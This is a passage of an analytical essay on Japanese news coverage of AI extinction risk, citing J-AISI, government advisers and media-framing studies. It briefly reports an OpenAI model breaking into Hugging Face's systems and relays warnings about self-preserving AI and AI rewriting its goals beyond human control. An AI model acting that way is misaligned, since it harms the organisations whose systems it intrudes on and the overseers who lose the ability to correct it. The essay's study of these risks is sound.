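The obvious source for a Japanese journalist writing about AI safety is the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which the government launched on 14 February 2024. Its secretariat is housed in a public agency for information technology, and many of its staff are on loan from companies and ministries. Koskinen puts its funding at 380 million yen in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget and 8.8 billion yen (about $56 million) in the fiscal 2025 one. The total Koskinen wants for the independent groups is less than 4% of the fiscal 2025 amount.

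The institute has grown more slowly than its budget. It had 31 staff in April 2026, although the prime minister had told it to aim for the size of its British counterpart, which has about 200. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) attributes the slow growth to a shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil service pay. It also describes J-AISI as a "virtual organization" that has difficulty responding quickly because its many partner bodies work under different rules.

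In the same report, J-AISI defines AI safety as a state in which people maintain safety and fairness to reduce "societal risks" from the use of AI, protect privacy, and keep systems secure and open to checking. Societal risks include physical, psychological and economic ones. The definition doesn't exclude human extinction, which is a physical risk, but the institute's work has mostly been for organisations that want to use AI. In the year to March 2026 it produced a free tool for testing AI systems, a guide to data quality and a handbook for companies appointing a chief AI officer. It also ran working groups on robotics and health care, and showed a video on robot safety at a trade fair. The audiences for its talks included the AI Governance Association, which represents industry.

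J-AISI has a cooperation agreement with Anthropic, but it has published no evaluations of the most advanced models, according to Koskinen, whose groups would like some of its money and who is open about being frustrated. It now plans to develop ways to evaluate how people could misuse such models. In October 2026, a month after the extinction warnings, it held its first joint technical workshop with South Korea's institute. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that 30 people attended and that the Korean side presented its work on policy research, model evaluation and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. All of this is useful, but a journalist who wanted to know whether AI might kill everyone would find that J-AISI's expertise is in other areas.

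### The advocates' own explanations

Advocates in Japan have often discussed among themselves why existential risk attracts so little interest. One of the main reasons they give is the language barrier, because most of the debate takes place in English. ALIGN's introductory course on alignment, which it announced as the first in Japanese, began only in July 2024. Koskinen reports that many Japanese decision-makers are willing to learn about AI risk but don't have enough to read in Japanese.

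Language is a more plausible obstacle for a busy member of parliament than for a newspaper with a New York bureau. Machine translation has also lowered the barrier, and some Japanese advocates use it to take part in English discussions. But language may still keep Japanese reporters from finding sources in their own country. Many people in Japan's AI safety groups came from overseas, and Koskinen complains that they often leave after about six months because they can't find funding. A reporter who needs a short quotation in Japanese before the evening deadline may not know they exist.

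Other items on the lists concern attitudes. Advocates say that people in Japan don't realise how soon human-level AI might be possible, find a danger as large as extinction hard to take seriously, and hesitate to raise a problem that their superiors haven't mentioned. They also say that people there prefer concrete problems to abstract ones. An abstract argument for AI safety might start with assumptions about how an intelligent system pursues goals, move to a small chance of a particular catastrophe, and end with the conclusion that people must act now. For Japan, a lawyer in the Tokyo group recommends a concrete argument, which would start with the high chance that AI will disrupt society and end with the conclusion that the government should start gathering information.

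Advocates who follow this advice may get more coverage of AI safety but no more coverage of extinction. The advice also relies on an untested generalisation about how Japanese people think, and advocates disagree about how they do. Some think an affection for robots leads people in Japan to underestimate the danger, while Koskinen thinks Japan's caution about technology would make it easier to win over than most Western countries.

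### Fifteen experts on the government's panel

Since advocates have so little reach, the choice of other experts matters more. Japan's Cabinet Office published a summary of what its AI panel discussed on 9 April 2026, as it prepared to revise the national plan. Fourteen members took part and one sent written comments. They included five university academics, five company executives, two commercial lawyers, the head of J-AISI and the head of an international centre for AI experts in Tokyo. None represented ALIGN or another advocacy group.

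The membership changes slowly. The government's first AI council had eight members when it met in May 2023, according to the meeting's official summary, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). Seven of the eight were still advising the government in April 2026, including the chair, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo.

Extinction doesn't appear in the April summary, but some of the remarks come close to describing the loss of human control. Yuko Harayama, who runs the experts' centre, warned that people could end up "out of the loop" and unable to act on systems that exceed their mental capacities. Yosuke Okada, the head of the AI company ABEJA, said AI was approaching a stage from which there was no turning back, and suggested requiring AI systems, instead of people, to guarantee safety. Okada also wanted AI to raise Japan's real growth rate by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Another executive, Kunihiro Tanaka,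 said AI was finding and attacking unknown flaws within tens of minutes of the release of new device software.

A journalist could have written an alarming article from these comments. The summary was on a public website, and the speakers were establishment figures who would have been easy to quote. But the summary runs to a dozen pages, mostly about growth, data and skills, and no speaker described how those dangers could lead to a permanent catastrophe.

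Matsuo's own contribution was about strategy, including deciding what the government expected of groups in Japan such as students, banks, local authorities and the media. The summary doesn't record what Matsuo, the chair of the government's panel, expected of the media, but he apparently saw news organisations as participants in the AI strategy as well as observers of it.

### The professor whom everyone calls

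Matsuo is probably Japan's best-known AI researcher. Matsuo's laboratory lists media appearances in Asahi Shimbun Digital (University of Tokyo, *Prof. Matsuo’s comments were published in Asahi Shimbun Digital*, 2025), NHK, TV Tokyo and Nikkei Business. The list shows that journalists call Matsuo, but not how often they call others. *Yutaka Matsuo*, a University of Tokyo staff profile, lists Matsuo as chair of the Japan Deep Learning Association since 2017 and an outside director of SoftBank Group, one of the world's largest investors in AI, since 2019. These posts give Matsuo a professional stake in AI's success, though they don't make Matsuo's views wrong.

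Matsuo did write about AI escaping human control in the 2016 article on ethics that later went to a Cabinet Office panel. Matsuo and colleagues reported that nearly all the experts on their academic society's ethics committee rejected the idea of a risk from AI itself, mainly because nobody knew how to build an AI that could improve itself. They also cited foreign researchers who were tired of the subject. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio thought people were confusing intelligence with traits that humans evolved, such as the desire to survive or dominate, and Andrew Ng compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

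The article was more careful than these quotations suggest. Its writers accepted that they couldn't prove the risk was zero, noted that experts had misjudged technologies before, and said researchers therefore had to take the possibility seriously. They praised a study by Google researchers of how an AI can cause harm by pursuing a badly specified goal, and found the dangers it described believable. The study's lead author was Dario Amodei, who called for a slowdown ten years later as head of Anthropic.

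The case that Matsuo and the others made in 2016 depended on the state of the technology, which has since changed. The government said in its July 2026 plan that "AI creating AI" is now possible. OECD's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Warns of Existential Risk from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that Bengio, one of the sceptics they cited, now warns that AI systems with a goal of preserving themselves could cause human extinction. An interviewer could fairly ask Matsuo whether the committee's conclusion still holds, and his answer would give Japanese news outlets a domestic story from a domestic source.

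### A disagreement that became a principle

Some experts with official positions doubted that people could control AI. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), a study of official documents and interviews with three committee members, describes how a communications ministry group drafted guidelines for AI research in 2016 and 2017. One interviewee recalled that computer scientists in the group argued that humans would not be able to control AI, while legal scholars insisted that humans must control it. The group settled on abstract, non-binding wording that both sides could accept, and "controllability" became one of nine principles.

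Takahashi, who now leads ALIGN, contributed to those guidelines as an expert. The interviewee didn't name the computer scientists, so Takahashi may not have been one of them. Still, future advocates and government advisers were clearly in contact. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that Matsuo had helped start the brain-inspired AI project that Yamakawa later chaired.

Experts on an official committee in Japan argued about losing control of AI almost a decade before the warnings of 2026, but the published guidelines turned their argument into a principle that was hard to object to. A reporter who read only the guidelines would not have known there had been a dispute.

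The academic society's ethics guidelines, released at about the same time, had a similar effect. A member of the committee behind them said they were meant to reassure the public that AI researchers were "not mad scientists". Researchers who worry about their public image have a reason not to bring up frightening scenarios with the press, even if they discuss them in private.

### The case against talking about extinction

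Several Japanese experts have argued that extinction is the wrong thing to worry about. One is Satoshi Kurihara, a computer scientist at Keio University, who published *AI脅威論の正体と人とAIとの共生* ("What lies behind the AI threat, and how people and AI can live together") in a communications ministry journal in 2021. Kurihara wrote that current AI was still a tool, an extension of the pocket calculator, and that films made people uneasy about it. If a company replaces its clerks with software, people have used a tool to take other people's jobs. Kurihara thought the real problems included biased data and autonomous weapons.

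Yet Kurihara also explained how tools can get out of control without wanting anything. Suppose many share-trading programs are set to sell when prices fall sharply, and a few also sell when words such as "terrorism" suddenly spread on social media. A burst of alarming posts makes those few sell, which pushes prices down and makes the rest sell too. The market crashes within moments, even though every program did what its designer intended. Kurihara feared that a swarm of armed drones could get out of control in the same way.

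Kurihara expected the next generation of AI to have its own goals, which would make it harder to control. Developers, Kurihara said, must prevent it from rewriting those goals. Kurihara also thought the realistic way to supervise complex AI was to use other AI, which would leave people less and less room to intervene. Someone who fears extinction could accept nearly all of this. The main disagreement is about when such systems will arrive and whether developers can keep the systems' goals fixed. AI agents have made the question of timing more urgent than it was in 2021.

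A 2025 CSIS white paper on Japan's AI policy makes a different argument, separating "real social risks" from anxiety about future AI. It argues that a country that fears extinction will want strict rules before anything has gone wrong, but that such rules are hard to pass in Japan, quickly go out of date and discourage innovation. Non-binding guidelines can change as the technology does, and the government can add firm rules in fields where the danger is already plain, as it did for driverless cars.

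This is a reasonable way to deal with limited accidents that happen more than once, because people can learn from the first. It works badly for a catastrophe that nobody survives. The paper says that Japan doesn't share the West's anxiety about future AI, and explains this by religion and popular culture, but it doesn't try to show that such a catastrophe is unlikely. Pew's survey only partly supports the claim about anxiety, because it found the Japanese less concerned than Westerners but not unusually excited. In any case, a lack of public fear can explain a government's policy without showing that the policy is safe.

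Journalists who consult experts like these may be reporting Japanese expert opinion accurately. If most specialists in Japan think extinction is a distraction, a newspaper that gives the subject little space is neglecting a minority view. No published survey shows what Japanese AI researchers as a whole now believe.

### Which came first?

Thin coverage could also explain why there are few advocates. If the press ignores existential risk, students don't hear about it, donors see no reason to pay for research on it, and the people who care give up or move abroad. Newspapers then have even fewer people to call. Koskinen knows about a dozen people who left the field after failing to find money in Japan, and estimates that the true number is two to four times higher. But Koskinen blames grants and job security, and foreign foundations can pay for research in Tokyo regardless of what Japanese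 newspapers print.

It is hard to tell whether advocates increase coverage or coverage creates advocates, because the two would tend to grow together in either case. The September warnings help because they increased coverage independently of Japanese advocates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how a debate among specialists reached millions of ordinary people in America within days, and by 11 September Akahata was reporting Coxon's warning in Japanese. Japanese news organisations therefore didn't need local campaigners in order to take up the subject. If coverage also creates advocates, ALIGN and AI Safety Tokyo should have more members, donors and calls from reporters in the following year.

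The reverse test would take something advocates did in a quiet month, such as publishing the June 2025 manifesto, and look for Japanese articles in the following weeks. The English commentary in The Japan Times may be an example, but it also appeared in India, which suggests an international column more than a Japanese newsroom responding to a local campaign.

Japanese journalists have sought interviews about powerful AI, but not necessarily with advocates. In July 2026, a Nikkei Business interviewer said that Anthropic's Mythos model had shocked the world and asked what recent breakthroughs would mean for "business and society", according to the transcript on archive.tw. In October, about three months after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the technology site ITmedia ran a headline about the lessons of an "AI runaway accident" and the key to "safe driving".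 For that article, *OpenAI幹部が明かす“AI暴走事故”の教訓*, Shimada (2026) interviewed Chris Lehane, an executive at OpenAI.

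## What do comparisons with other subjects and other countries show?

Friendly robots in popular culture, press clubs and a shortage of advocates could each produce upbeat coverage of AI, so we can't distinguish between these explanations by reading Japanese AI stories alone. But they predict different coverage of other subjects and in other countries.

| Explanation | Other subjects in Japan | Other countries |
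|---|---|---|
| Robot culture | Only AI and robots should get unusually favourable coverage | Countries without a tradition of friendly robots should worry more about AI |
| Press clubs and official sources | Any technology the government promotes should get favourable coverage | Countries where reporters depend less on officials should report more dangers |
| Too few advocates | Newspapers should report a danger once people in Japan campaign about it | Countries with more advocates should run more stories about extinction |

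Nuclear power already counts against the press-club prediction, because the Asahi came to oppose a technology that the government promoted.

### Genes, stem cells and brains

Takeda, Komata and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of media coverage concerning the social implications*, collected 37,009 articles from the Asahi, Mainichi, Yomiuri and Nikkei on three life sciences: genetic modification, regenerative medicine (which aims to repair the body with stem cells) and brain science. They coded a random sample of 1,805 articles for the frames used, allowing more than one frame per article.

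| Frame | Genetic modification | Regenerative medicine | Brain science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful tool | 42% | 57% | 51% |
| Dangerous or uncertain | 21% | 2% | 3% |
| In need of rules or ethical limits | 40% | 38% | 13% |
| A contest between nations | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Impossible to stop | 3% | 2% | 4% |

Usefulness was the most common frame in all three fields. Regenerative medicine had the most favourable coverage, even though it has no popular children's character like the robot cat Doraemon. Favourable coverage of AI may therefore not depend on robot stories. Those stories could still make the coverage somewhat more favourable, but measuring their effect would mean coding AI articles with the same frames.

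Genetic modification is the exception. Between 1997 and 2002, during the debate over the safety of genetically modified food, danger appeared in slightly more articles (24%) than usefulness did (23%). The government was investing in all three sciences, so if reliance on officials explained the coverage, each should have been covered similarly. Unlike the other two, modified food drew objections from consumers, which newspapers often reported. That fits the advocates explanation best, although the danger was also easier to write about because Japan had been through a scare over mad cow disease and readers could find modified soybeans in their kitchens.

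Officials may have influenced calls for control of genetic modification, which were most common when the government was regulating food labels and, later, when guidelines for genome editing appeared.

The averages can give too much weight to short periods, because Takeda and colleagues coded up to 100 articles from each period, however long it lasted. The single year 2014 makes up a sixth of the sample on regenerative medicine. That was the year of the STAP cell scandal, in which a celebrated new way of making stem cells turned out to involve research misconduct. Without 2014, the share of articles that present regenerative medicine as useful rises from 57% to 60%.

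Newspapers outside Japan also cover new science favourably. Earlier research found that British, American and Canadian papers were optimistic about regenerative medicine, and Takeda and colleagues consider their own results broadly similar to those from other countries, especially in Europe. This shared tendency can help explain why Japanese papers cover AI favourably, but not why their coverage of extinction would differ from that of foreign papers.

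How the articles handled ethics may be more relevant. Stories about regenerative medicine often said that a discovery would start an ethical debate, or that one was needed, but went no further. At a round table, Japanese science journalists discussed why. Their field developed alongside national projects such as nuclear power and space development, so they were used to explaining science or criticising policy, but not to questioning science itself. Ethical questions also involve the responsibility of ordinary citizens, which is awkward for journalists who see their job as criticising the powerful. And when they asked humanities scholars for comment, the scholars often replied with resignation that some things can't be disputed in the face of scientific progress.

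This testimony comes from a few journalists, but it suggests a cause that would remain if press clubs were abolished. A reporter who treats AI as a policy story can criticize the government's budget or its safeguards without asking whether anyone should build superintelligence, a question that warnings of extinction raise directly. More advocates might not help much either if reporters thought the question was outside their job.

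The habit doesn't explain everything in the AI coverage. National rivalry appeared in only 4–6% of life-science articles, even though a Japanese team had created the most famous stem cells of the period. It was a main theme of the editorials on the AI plan, so the fear of falling behind other countries may be more typical of AI coverage than of Japanese science reporting in general.

### How fake news came home

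Most of the extinction stories of autumn 2026 were about events in America. Japanese press coverage of fake news also began with events there. In *News on Fake News*, Cheng (2023) mapped which words tended to appear together in 1,624 articles from the four largest national dailies between 2016 and 2021. In 2016 and 2017, the articles were mainly about Donald Trump, the American media and American elections. From 2018, they mostly treated fake news as a social problem that starts with information on the internet, in Japan as well as in the United States.

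Cheng and Mitomo (2018) found 624 articles on fake news in the five national dailies from 2015 to 2017, in an earlier paper titled *News on Fake News*. If the two searches were similar, at least 1,000 of Cheng's articles date from 2018 or later, so newspapers kept covering the subject long after the election that introduced it.

Japan had false rumours before 2018. After the Kumamoto earthquake of April 2016, a man posted online that a lion had escaped from the zoo, and police later arrested him. But Japanese has an older word for such rumours, デマ (*dema*), and Cheng's sample consists of articles about "fake news", so part of the change may be that journalists adopted an imported label for something they already covered. Similarly, if reporters began to describe AI accidents at Japanese companies in the language of the American warnings, a count of existential-risk stories would rise even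 if the accidents were no worse.

A strict version of the press-club explanation doesn't fit this case, because the big dailies ran hundreds of stories about an American dispute that no Japanese ministry had announced. It is less clear why the subject became a domestic issue. FactCheck Initiative Japan, a group that promotes fact-checking, started in 2017, which fits the explanation that coverage depends on advocates. The communications ministry set up a panel on online platforms in 2018, which fits equally well with the explanation that reporters rely on officials.

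The comparison with AI is also limited because reporters can interview people in a Japanese town frightened by a false rumour today, but they will never have a local case of extinction to cover. The nearest equivalent would be an AI system escaping its operators' control at a Japanese bank or hospital, which reporters could easily cover as a cybersecurity story.

### South Korea and Taiwan

Business is also prominent in South Korean coverage of AI. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, collected 56,468 Korean-language articles that mentioned generative AI, published by 115 outlets on the portal Naver between January 2023 and June 2024. A program sorted the articles' 1.8 million sentences into topics. The largest was what companies were doing with generative AI, followed by AI and robots, new business models, the chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and company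 profits and share prices. These topics resemble Nikkei's, but the six largest contain only 12% of the sentences, so they don't show what most of the coverage was about.

Kim and Jung compared the language of each topic with definitions of 22 risks, using the same cosine measure that Tanioka applied to Nikkei. The best match in the news was cybersecurity, at 0.58, followed by misuse (here mainly plagiarism and cheating) at 0.56, disruption of industries at 0.52 and governance at 0.51. The 22 risks didn't include extinction. Governance was the closest to it, because its definition includes problems with human control over AI.

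These scores measure how closely an article's wording matches the definition of a risk, not whether the article warns about it. A cheerful article about a company's new security software could score about as high for cybersecurity risk as a report of a break-in. At least one reader did raise the fear of AI taking over, in a comment that compared ChatGPT to *The Terminator* and imagined machines keeping humans as servants.

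South Korea is a poor test of whether friendly fictional robots or press clubs better explain the coverage, because it seems to have some of both. Korean reporters belong to press corps attached to ministries, a system with roots in the period of Japanese rule, and President Roh Moo-hyun's attempts to break it up in the 2000s didn't last. The country's best-known cartoon robot, Robot Taekwon V (1976), is a hero. How much either affects Korean AI coverage is unknown, and both explanations would predict a business-heavy press.

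The Korean results include one small departure from the official line. The government's guidelines on generative AI focused most on leaks of sensitive information, which were not among the five best matches in the news. But the guidelines were for the public sector, where leaks are an obvious worry, so journalists had little reason to adopt the same priorities.

Kung (2026) coded 988 articles from four outlets, including a business daily, for a Taiwanese master's thesis, *When ChatGPT Took Center Stage*. Kung found that the coverage combined optimism about technology with national feeling. Taiwan is central to the world's supply of AI chips, so articles on generative AI often became articles about Taiwan's competitiveness.

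Newspapers may simply write about the part of AI that their country sells, which would fit both countries and is a simpler explanation than robots or press clubs. South Korea and Taiwan sell chips, while Japan sells robots and factory machinery. Coverage may also depend on what a country hopes to stop buying from abroad. Bárbara Mota studied 6,829 articles from twelve newspapers in richer and poorer countries, and found that the rivalry between the United States and China was one of the main themes. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026), which summarises the study, hopes were highest in the developing world, especially that AI would reduce dependence on foreign technology. Japan is rich, but its government expresses much the same hope when it talks about "AI sovereignty".

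The United States doesn't fit this explanation, however. American companies lead the world in AI, and American newspapers are gloomier about it than most.

### Is the American press the unusual one?

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared AI coverage from January 2022 to September 2024 by English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The researchers used two language models to summarise the moral of each of 8,924 articles in a sentence and a few keywords. North American morals featured risk, greed and exploitation more often than those from the other regions, and progress and cooperation less often. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than in the other regions.

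This could mean that North American journalists worry more about AI, or that they are more negative about everything. To find out which, Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles about other subjects that either mentioned AI or matched the search by accident.

| Estimated chance that an article is negative | Articles about AI | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| Each of the other regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

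North American articles were more negative than those from other regions, both about AI and about other subjects. The gap was 18–20 points for AI and 16–26 points for other subjects, so it wasn't unusually large for AI. Within North America, articles about AI were less negative than articles about other subjects.

Piper and Pearman also adjusted for how negative each AI article was, which cut the gap in cautionary morals from 15.1 points to 5.0. But an article about how AI might kill everyone is negative because it contains a warning, so comparing it only with equally negative articles removes some of the concern about AI that the researchers set out to measure. The adjustment therefore probably exaggerates how much of the gap is due to general negativity, and the articles on other subjects are better evidence.

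Piper and Pearman didn't include Japan, so their results apply to it only by analogy. Their choice of regions may also make North America look more unusual than it is, since China's English-language outlets are largely state-run and almost any free press would seem negative by comparison. But Ittefaq and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, compared 12 countries and also found North American coverage of AI relatively negative.

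De Boer and colleagues didn't check whether The Guardian and The New York Times were also more negative than Eastern newspapers about subjects other than robots, so a generally negative tone could account for some of the difference they found. The same check would be useful for Japanese-language papers. If the Yomiuri's coverage of crime, schools and the economy is also calmer than that of The New York Times, its calmer coverage of AI needs no special explanation.

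American caution may also have little to do with extinction. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found that they emphasised everyday uses and current effects of AI over speculative futures. The articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. This resembles announcement journalism, though without a press club. Critical coverage also appears outside the United States. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that found coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo more critical of AI than people had assumed.

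### How often newspapers elsewhere mention extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) comes closest to an international count. The researchers collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and had a language model list the harms that each article described. Of the 16,312 articles with at least one harm, 7.2% mentioned an existential risk, which the researchers defined as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The share was 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East, and 6.7% in North America.

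North American newspapers mentioned extinction slightly less often than average, despite their gloomy tone. This counts against the idea that Japanese coverage says little about extinction because Japan lacks advocates, since the United States has many of the world's AI safety organisations. The European figure better fits the explanation that journalists rely on officials. About two-thirds of the European articles were British, and the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. Perhaps the subject gets into the news when a government raises it, though a regional average can't show that.

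Even these shares are too high as a measure of existential-risk framing, because a passing mention was enough to count. About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, or 2.8% of all the AI articles in the sample. The language model also made mistakes. In a test against human coders, a quarter of the harms it labelled existential were something else, and it missed 5% of the real ones. Correcting for both errors reduces the share to roughly 2.2%. (The instructions printed in the appendix can't have helped, since they define "existential threats" as inequalities in access to AI, apparently by a copying error.)

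Japan supplied 1,560 of the articles, all in English, but Allaham and colleagues don't report its results separately. Japanese articles made up 15% of the Asian sample and Indian articles 48%, so an Asian average mostly reflects coverage in other countries.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a six-country study by the same researchers, does not cover Japan. Among articles that reported harms, 20.0% in the American press and 21.4% in the Israeli press mentioned failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that ranges from weak safeguards on chatbots to mass death. Right-leaning American outlets tended to write about catastrophe, while left-leaning ones tended to write about unreliable products. In Japan, by contrast, the Communist Party's newspaper demanded urgent international controls in the autumn of 2026.

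The 2.2% figure could serve as a benchmark for Japanese-language news. By the rule of three, if a random sample of about 140 Japanese articles on AI never mentioned extinction, that would be enough to show that Japan's share was lower. Researchers would need to use articles from the same years, 2022 to 2024, and similar search terms. The search terms matter because Allaham and colleagues included articles on subjects such as self-driving cars and virtual reality, which seldom involve extinction.
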